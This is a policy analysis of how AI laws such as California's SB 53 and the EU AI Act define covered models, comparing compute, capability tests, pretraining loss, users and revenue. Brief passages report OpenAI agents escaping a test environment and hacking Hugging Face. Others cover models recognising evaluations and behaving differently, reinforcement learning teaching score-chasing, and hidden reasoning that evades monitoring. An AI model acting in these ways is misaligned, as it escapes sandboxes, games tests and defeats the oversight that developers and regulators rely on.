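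The high line classifies 14 of the 20 models correctly and the low line 12, so the high line is better if every error is equally bad. But missing a dangerous model is usually worse than covering a harmless one. The low line covers two more dangerous models and four more harmless ones, so it is better if missing a dangerous model is more than twice as bad as covering a harmless one. If the law's duties cost $1 million per model, for instance, covering the six extra models would cost $6 million, so covering each of the two dangerous ones would have to prevent more than $3 million of expected damage on average. Covering a dangerous model would prevent that much if it reduced the chance of a billion-dollar disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points.

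The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the law demands. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Covering a harmless model under a law like this imposes a fairly small burden, which favours a low threshold. The burden would be much greater if developers had to wait for a licence before each release.

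Researchers have no agreed list of the real models that could contribute to a catastrophe, so they can count how many models a threshold catches but not how many of those it catches correctly.

### How many models are above each line

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models whose training probably took at least 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 fell below that threshold but could not confidently rule them out. It estimated that only two of the 33 exceeded 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold.

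| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the estimate | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low | Probably not |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Perhaps |
| xAI's Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High | Yes |
| OpenAI's o3 | No figure | Speculative | Unknown |

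Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, because many developers publish too little about their training. In such cases it often estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then finds the compute that would explain the new model's scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model estimated at exactly 10^26 could have a true figure as low as 4.5 × 10^25 or as high as 2.2 × 10^26. The method therefore can't determine whether a model near California's threshold is above it.

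These estimates are also poor evidence that compute tracks capability, because the method assumes it does. Epoch did not use the method for "reasoning" models such as o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many "notable" models will exceed 10^26. A model is notable if, for example, it is state of the art, highly cited or historically important. The median projection is about 10 models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The alternative scenarios range from about 10 to 80 models for 2027, and from 61 to 528 for 2030. For the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

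A law may cover more models than such projections suggest. Epoch AI counts each large training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Under SB 53, the compute total for a modified model includes the original training run. If a developer trains a model above the threshold and then releases five modified versions, all five appear to be frontier models.

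On the other hand, the median projection assumes that compute for the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, and there is little public evidence for such growth. In mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is only slightly more than xAI used for Grok 3, released in February 2025. Other companies may have done larger runs without publishing the details.

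### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less". The post adds that, according to a later clarification on social media, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial phase. California's SB 53 also counts this training.

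The disclosure gives no totals for individual models. "Considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, or 5 × 10^24, which is below it. "Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26, while several models in its Opus series used less.

Anthropic had made a narrower disclosure before. Willison (2025) reproduced a March 2025 note in which a writer said Anthropic had told them that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. Many of those later models were evidently still below California's threshold.

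Whether the threshold should have covered these models depends on its purpose. The California Department of Technology has to recommend changes that make the definition apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". By that standard, the threshold has missed at least some models, on Anthropic's own account. But if the purpose is to address catastrophic risk, the threshold has missed a model only if that model could contribute to a catastrophe. A model might advance the frontier in medicine or mathematics without being much help to an attacker.

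In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

This does not mean that the models were below 10^26. SB 53 also limits which incidents a developer must report. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists them as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training) or a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around safety controls. An attack on another company that injured nobody could fall outside this list however much compute the model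 had used, in which case lowering the compute threshold would not make the attack reportable.

### What follows under SB 53

A Claude model trained with a total of 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under California law, even if it was the best model in the world on the day of its release. Anthropic therefore does not have to publish a transparency report for it, because that duty applies to new or substantially modified frontier models. Anthropic's published plan for managing catastrophic risks does not have to cover the model either, because the statute's definition of such risks is limited to those from frontier models. For the same reason, Anthropic does not have to report critical safety incidents involving the model.

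A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the definition on the California Department of Technology's website sets no time limit. If Anthropic has ever trained such a model, it remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller. It would also be a *large* frontier developer, because its annual revenue is well over $500 million.

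In that case, Anthropic must publish its risk plan and review it at least once a year. According to National Law Review, it must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law bars retaliation against employees who report such risks. These duties apply to the company year-round, but most of what it has to assess and report concerns its models above the threshold.

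If Anthropic had never begun to train such a model, it would have no duties under the act. That is possible but unlikely. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, is above the threshold, although the likely range starts at half the threshold. Nesov also expects Anthropic to start a training run of roughly 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 2027. Starting that run would make Anthropic a frontier developer even before the model was finished.

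The difference between the model's status and the developer's could matter more if companies don't release their largest models. Suppose a developer trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses it only internally and sells smaller models that learned from it to the public. SB 53 would apply to the internal model, but it would apply to the smaller models only if they also exceeded the threshold.

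### Why less training compute can be enough

Developers can get more capability from each operation by cleaning their data, improving a model's design or choosing better training settings. DeepSeek-V2 is a possible example: its training used about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimated 4.6 × 10^24 from its test scores. Part of the gap may be error in the method, but unusually efficient training would also make the estimate too high.

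Epoch AI cites estimates that better methods multiply the effect of training compute by between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. After one year, a developer could therefore match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 1.9 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^25. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 tripled the effect of compute. If so, a model that previously needed 3 × 10^26 operations now needs about 10^26, which is California's threshold.

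A small model can inherit capability from a larger one through distillation, which trains the smaller "student" model to imitate answers generated by the larger "teacher". The student may also be trained on the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which provides more information than a single correct answer.

Take an invented teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its student uses 50 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

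6 × (50 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The student was trained with one-fiftieth of the teacher's compute and is below both the Californian and European thresholds. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, warns that developers could bypass SB 53 by training models this way. It suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute towards the student's total, which would put this student at about 3.06 × 10^26.

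Counting the teacher's compute causes a different problem, because a tiny phone model trained by the same teacher would also have a total above 3 × 10^26, even if it could do little more than suggest replies to text messages. New York's original RAISE Act dealt with this by covering a distilled model only if its own compute cost more than $5 million. Lawfare also acknowledges that it may be hard to trace a student back to a teacher with open weights. Anyone can download such a teacher and run it privately, leaving no record with its developer.

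**Computation spent on answers.** A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 200 times as many. The extra computation can make the answer much better, but it adds nothing to the training total.

Users can also run a model many times. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a certain computer on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

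1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

This works best for tasks where success is obvious, as it usually is with a break-in. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would find it much harder to tell which of 100 sets of instructions was right.

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024. This was roughly when reasoning models arrived and developers began to focus more on reinforcement learning. The effects of these two changes can't be separated by timing alone, and of the two, SB 53 counts only reinforcement learning toward its threshold.

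### A lower line

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all this and propose a lower number. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover more models that were trained efficiently, probably including many of the Claude models that California's threshold misses. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training used 3.4 × 10^25 operations. For the 2026 models, this is a guess until Anthropic publishes their compute totals.

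Anthropic has itself proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's June 2026 framework would cover a developer of very large models only if it also had yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic has since sent members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework.

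Anthropic would almost certainly be covered under its own proposal, so it is hard to dismiss the lower threshold as an attempt to escape regulation. The money tests make that threshold easier to defend. In the invented example, the low threshold covered 8 harmless models. If small developers had made 4 of those and none of the dangerous ones, exempting small developers would raise the share of covered models that are dangerous from 50% to 67% without missing any more dangerous ones. But if a small developer had made one of the dangerous models, the law would miss it at any compute threshold.

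A lower threshold also covers more old models. GPT-4, released in 2023, is above 10^25, although much better models have long since replaced it. And no training threshold, however low, can measure how much computation people will use to run a model.

backslashN's main concern is a different one. Some proposed international agreements would limit dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters, and backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The same is true of domestic thresholds. If only models above 10^26 could do serious harm, California's line would be in a good place despite Anthropic's disclosure.

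### A first filter

Another reply is that compute should only decide which models need closer examination. In the invented example, the low line would send 16 models for testing. Suppose the testers recognise 7 of the 8 dangerous models and clear 6 of the 8 harmless ones. The law's heavier duties then apply to 9 models, 7 of them dangerous. The duties therefore cover 88% of the dangerous models, and 78% of the models covered are dangerous. Both percentages are higher than with the high line alone.

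This works only if the first line is low, because later testing can remove harmless models from the list but cannot add dangerous ones that the filter left out. With the high line as the filter, even perfect testers could find at most 6 of the 8 dangerous models.

California's threshold therefore looks too high for a filter, since some frontier models are below it. The EU's lower threshold works better as a filter because providers above it can contest their models' status and the Commission can add models below it. This approach requires more EU staff, who must examine providers' arguments and look for capable models below the threshold.

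### A number that others can check

Defenders also argue that critics have no alternative that is as easy to check. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, accepts that SB 53's definition of a frontier model could be better but says the compute and revenue thresholds give the law a clear and narrow scope. California's legislature evidently values clarity too, since it told the California Department of Technology to aim for simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

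Compute does well on the first two, but outside verification has worked less well in practice. The cloud bills and chip records that would let an auditor check a total are seldom public. Epoch AI, which specialises in estimating training compute, could not give a figure for eight of its 33 models. The public learned that most of the 2026 Claude models were below California's threshold only because Anthropic chose to announce it, and still can't tell which ones.

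This is a weakness in disclosure rather than in the measure itself, and a legislature could easily fix it. It could require large developers to report the training compute of every model they release above, say, 10^24 operations, with no other duties attached. Developers near the legal threshold already have to calculate these totals to know whether the law applies to them. For distilled models, developers could also name the teacher model. Officials would then have a reliable list of the models on each side of any proposed threshold, and could test some of those just below it for dangerous capabilities.

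## Capability, loss, reach and company size as criteria

Training compute is one of many things a law could measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts possible thresholds into four groups, based on the developer, the cost of making a model, the model itself or its impact after release. It also gives an example of each kind from another field.

| Group | Example for AI | Example from another field | When the figure is first known |
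|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees or revenue | Firms with at most 10 employees need not keep some US records of workplace injuries | At any time |
| Cost | Training compute or money spent | US air-pollution permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in US children's products | After training |
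| Impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | After release |

The report advises legislators to start from the law's purpose. Company size suits a law meant to spare start-ups, test results suit one meant to prevent misuse, and reach suits one meant to prevent large-scale disruption. The report then advises them to check when the chosen figure becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. Verification matters because a company has an incentive to decide that a law does not apply to it. The report cites earlier AI policy in New York, where companies made that decision themselves and many took no visible steps to comply.

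### Capability compared with the best models

Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the most advanced general-purpose models. Anyone with access to a finished model can make this comparison, and it is fairly easy if rival models have published scores on the same tests. But Article 3(64) does not specify which tests to use, and one model may be best at mathematics while another is best at biology. It is also unclear whether unreleased models count. In December 2026 Anthropic published scores for three internal models alongside its released ones. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. If another company's new model scored 180, it would beat every released Claude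 model but score well below Anthropic's best internal model.

A relative standard also rises as models improve. Suppose the best models this year can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. In two years, a new model with the same ability may be far from the best, so it would not meet the definition, even if the virus were just as dangerous. Article 3(64) therefore suits a law for monitoring the newest and least understood models better than one for preventing a specific harm.

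When the European Commission designates a model itself, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the act. These include the model's size, training data and test results, and the cost, time or energy that training took. They also include the model's reach, measured by registered end users or by whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The annex does not weight the criteria, so a provider whose model has few parameters, good test scores and 9,000 business users cannot tell from the list what the Commission will decide.

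### Tests for dangerous abilities

A law can instead set a fixed standard for a particular ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. The standard does not change when rival models improve, and it relates more directly to the harm than general capability does. The developer or an outside evaluator can test a model against it, but only once the model exists, and writing good tests takes skill.

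Capability estimates can be very imprecise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If a law had covered models able to complete 24-hour tasks, this result would not have settled whether it applied to Opus 4.6.

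The interval was so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made the upper limit of its ability hard to find. Harder tasks would help, but testers have to keep producing them as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure.

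The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, which is steadier than the result of a single test. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the interval spans less than three months of progress. However, the index measures general ability, and a specialised model might be dangerous despite a mediocre score.

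An outside index can also change. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* explains that Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method for its index to get better estimates of uncertainty. If a statute had named a score on the index, the new method might have changed which models the law covered.

Failure on a test is weaker evidence than success. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do it, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor instructions or too few attempts. It may also have recognised the test and behaved differently. 机器之心 reports that Fable 5.2 showed more awareness of being evaluated than three other recent Claude models. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to unreleased models, which should at least make poor testing less likely.

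### How well a model predicts text

Developers learn another number at the end of pre-training, before they start reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text that it has not seen. For each token, the loss is:

−ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. The model's overall loss is the average over the test text. If it gave every correct token a probability of 40%, its loss would be about 0.92. At 50%, its loss would be about 0.69. Researchers also call this figure log-perplexity.

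In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own internal code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He sees this as a reason to track loss, since testers can't write a benchmark for an ability they have not thought of. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

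Pachocki admits that companies' loss figures are hard to compare. Loss depends on the test text and on how a company divides text into tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's measure and GPT-4o has 0.904 on OpenAI's, but this does not show that Claude predicts text better. The newsletter thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who reported a loss of 0.819 for a Microsoft model. That figure can be compared with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. A law based on loss would need a common test text, and somebody would have to keep it secret so that no developer could train on it.

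The same fall in loss can also correspond to different gains in ability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration of that size in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his comparison of four OpenAI models:

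| Model | Pretraining loss (lower means better prediction) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. That index is a version of Epoch's, and the two are not directly comparable. But Epoch's public scores also put o3 above o1, with intervals that do not overlap, so a large gain with almost no change in loss is not unique to Anthropic's index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

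Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could, for example, change how training slows down towards the end or train the model partly on a different objective. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing as long as reinforcement learning still produced a good product. Lowering a capability score is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results.

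Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier. A mistake in how reinforcement learning rewards a model can teach it to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. In Anthropic's automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. His caution is justified, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being evaluated. He also concedes that models with stronger pre-training can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

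Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't reflect gains made after pre-training, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two men's positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would combine loss with a capability score taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

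The figures come from an argument about when companies should stop, but they are also useful for deciding which models a law should cover. Kaplan observes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A law could therefore cover a model just because its loss is very low, but it should never exempt one just because its loss is high. The EU's surface-area test for nanomaterials works the same way.

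### Users, training costs and revenue

The number of users is a good criterion for harms that grow with use. If a popular model gives biased advice about job applicants, a small bias can affect thousands of people. Such a model may be far from the frontier, so a threshold based on users would cover some models that a compute threshold misses.

The number of users is a poor criterion for catastrophic misuse, since one attacker may be enough. It also can't be measured before release, and a model that a company uses only internally has no outside users. The provider of an online service can easily count accounts, but one person may have several. If a developer lets people download a model, the developer may never learn how many of them run it.

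Training cost becomes known much earlier. But Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that Willison reproduced. SB 1047's $100 million cost test alone would therefore have excluded the model.

A sum of money is also easier to dispute than a number of operations. One company rents its chips at market prices, while another owns them and may count only electricity and wear. Someone has to decide whether a model's cost includes failed experiments and training text written by other models. *The California Report* considers training compute probably the most attractive measure of cost, partly because monetary costs are hard to compare across developers.

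Revenue appears in company accounts, which auditors already check. Under SB 53, a frontier developer counts as large and must publish a risk plan if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

*The California Report* warns against ordinary measures of company size because they can miss small companies with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and include huge companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. SB 53 avoids the second problem but not the first. A supermarket chain with billions in revenue has no duties unless it also trains a frontier model. But a new company with rich investors and no product could train the best model in the world and still count as small. If it earned its first $2 billion in 2027, it would become a large developer only in 2028.

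### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed basing regulation on the company rather than on each model. A law could cover any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research and development.

Many precautions concern the whole company. It has to protect its computers from thieves, supervise the models its own staff use and let employees report dangers, whichever model it is training. Under a company-based law, Anthropic could not fall outside these duties just because it found a way to train good models with less compute. Research spending is also a better test than revenue for a company with no product yet, and the company knows its research budget before training starts.

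If a law covered companies according to their spending on AI research, a carmaker that spends a billion dollars a year on self-driving software might fall under rules written for chatbots that could help make weapons. The law would need a definition of AI research spending that excludes self-driving software, which brings back the problem of defining the technology. A small company that distils a dangerous model from someone else's would probably spend too little to be covered. And when a large company releases a model for anyone to download, rules for the company do not bind the people who modify the model. A law that regulates companies may therefore still need some test for individual models.

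### Would developers know where they stand?

Critics object that developers cannot predict how officials will apply a qualitative test with many parts, a criticism Hacker and colleagues report from earlier research on the AI Act. The act does not define its benchmarks for high-impact capabilities, so it is unclear which models qualify, and officials might designate models unevenly or for political reasons. This uncertainty might also lead a cautious start-up to abandon a harmless project.

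The strength of this objection depends on who applies the criteria. If developers must apply them and pay a fine when they get it wrong, the objection is strong, and in the United States a court might find that the law fails to give fair notice. If the duties begin only when an official designates a model, the developer always knows whether its model is currently covered, but it still can't plan well because the designation may come after it has built a product around the model. Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by publishing score thresholds for the capability tests and letting developers ask for a ruling before they train a model.

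Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards supports another reply. A precise rule is worth the cost of writing when many people will use it, but only a few dozen companies may come near the frontier in the next few years. Deciding their hard cases one by one could cost less than writing a formula that soon goes out of date. This reply is much weaker for a law with a low threshold, which hundreds of developers might have to consult.

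### One model through two stages

A law can limit the uncertainty by using compute to select models for testing and capability to decide which of them face heavy duties. For example, it could require anyone planning to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, including those used for reinforcement learning, to notify a regulator, protect the model from theft and have it tested before putting it to use. It would require outside audits and a full safety plan only if the model reached a published score on a test of some dangerous ability, such as completing half of a set of hacking tasks.

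A small company plans a model for programmers. It will use 40 billion parameters for each token and train on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations

The company expects to use another 5 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.22 × 10^25. It therefore knows before training that it must notify the regulator and arrange the tests.

After pre-training, the company measures the model's loss on a common test text. The loss is lower than that of an earlier model that passed the hacking test, so the regulator warns the company to prepare for the heavier duties. They could have learned little from a higher loss, because the model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

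Once training ends, outside testers give the model 100 hacking tasks and it solves 56. If the tasks are a fair random sample, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 64%, which includes the 50% threshold. The law therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. The heavier duties apply if the company must prove that the model's true success rate is below 50%, but not if the regulator must prove that it is above. More testing could settle the matter. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would run from about 52% to 60%, and the heavier duties would apply under either rule.

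This model would not be a frontier model under SB 53, because its training took only about an eighth of the required compute. In the EU, it would be presumed to have systemic risk. But if the best models solved 90% of the hacking tasks and also beat it at everything else, the company could use those results to argue against the presumption, even though its own model can solve more than half of the hacking tasks.

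If the model had solved only 30 tasks, the imaginary law would not have required the audits or the safety plan. That exemption should not be permanent, because further reinforcement learning could make the model much better at hacking. The company would have to repeat the tests after any substantial new training, even if it used little additional compute.

The design fails if a rival's model reaches the same hacking score with 9 × 10^24 operations, because models below the 10^25 line don't have to be tested. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a company might stay at the frontier indefinitely without using more than 10^26 operations on any one model. Better methods could eventually make 10^25 too high as well. The regulator would therefore need the power to order tests of a model below the line, for instance one that did well on a public hacking benchmark. Developers could not always predict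 such an order, but it would only require them to have the model tested. The heavier duties would still depend on the published score.

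## Who may change the definition, and when

A power to test models below the threshold would give a regulator some time, but eventually someone has to change the threshold. How soon depends on how quickly training methods improve, and the choice to raise or lower it depends on the law's purpose.

### One number, drifting two ways

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take, two years from now:

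10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

The threefold rate is an assumption. It is within the range of 1.8 to 5.3 that Epoch AI cites, and a little above the 2.5 implied by a doubling every nine months. After two years, the answer would be 3.1 × 10^25 at the slowest rate and 3.6 × 10^24 at the fastest, a nearly ninefold difference.

Meanwhile, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the compute used for frontier training grows about fourfold a year. The largest publicly known runs have grown much more slowly since early 2025, but developers with smaller runs can still catch up. The table assumes fourfold annual growth for both a leading developer and a follower with a tenth of its compute.

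| Years from now | Operations needed for the ability | Follower's largest run | Leader's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

Whether a legislature would want to lower or raise a threshold of 10^26 operations after two years depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to control a dangerous ability, the threshold is now too high, because anyone who can afford 1.1 × 10^25 operations can build a model that has the ability and stay outside the law. It is too low for a law meant to cover only the few most advanced models, since it now includes models well behind the leading one.

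### Waiting for the legislature

The simplest method is to amend the statute. The EU's first substantive amendment of the AI Act took about eight months. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*), and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Lawmakers had a reason to hurry, since some of the duties they wanted to postpone were due to start that August. Even so, if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it would have halved in that time.

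California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, along with those of a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents this review as an answer to "scope creep", in which more and more developers cross a fixed threshold. But the wording is broad enough that the department could also recommend a lower threshold, since it must keep the definition aimed at models at the frontier.

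The department cannot change anything itself. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the removal of this power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that any update now needs a new act. California bills usually pass by September and take effect the next January, so a change recommended in January 2027 would probably apply from January 2028. By then SB 53 will have been in force for two years, and under the threefold assumption its threshold will be nine times too high for any ability it matched at the start.

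California's official list of the reports due, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed so far. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments for the first report until 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations. The department must assess "recent evidence", so it can still consider the disclosure, but other developers will not have had a chance to comment on it.

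The review must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. If a federal law or regulation defines the term, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. This could conflict with the department's other instructions. For example, SB 53 calls for definitions that outsiders can verify, but Executive Order 14409 relies on a score set through classified tests.

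More may soon depend on the definition. In November 2026, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting state officials order the emergency shutdown of dangerous AI systems and requiring independent auditors to test models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. If they attached these measures to the existing definition, wrongly including or excluding a model would affect whether it could be shut down or had to be tested, as well as whether its developer had to publish a report.

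### The European Commission's power

The European Commission can change the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without new legislation. Article 51(3) of the Act, reproduced in the Commission's *Article 51*, requires the Commission to amend them "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, a rule it writes under a power given by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can block the rule within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

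Article 51(3) gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change to the compute threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let a developer match the best models with less compute, but more efficient hardware can be a reason to raise it, since cheaper computing lets more developers pass it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, and mentions adding further thresholds as well as adjusting the present one. The Commission's power also covers benchmarks and indicators, so it could bring in test results.

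As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026. It had planned to brief EU countries on an update in September 2025, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. A month later, its science service published *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, in which outside experts Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed reviewing the threshold regularly with advice from expert groups. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that the Commission had still not committed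 to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

Critics of the delay mostly worry that the law will cover too much. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, told Taiwanese reporters that hundreds of models would pass the threshold in the next few years and that nobody knew how the Commission would supervise them (聯合新聞網, *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*).

However, if the EU raised the threshold to 10^26, any Claude model trained with an amount of compute between the old threshold and the new one would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission could still designate such models one by one, but the same internal note listed the criteria for doing so as a low priority. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts whose subjects include how to classify models, which should help with both changing the threshold and designating individual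 models.

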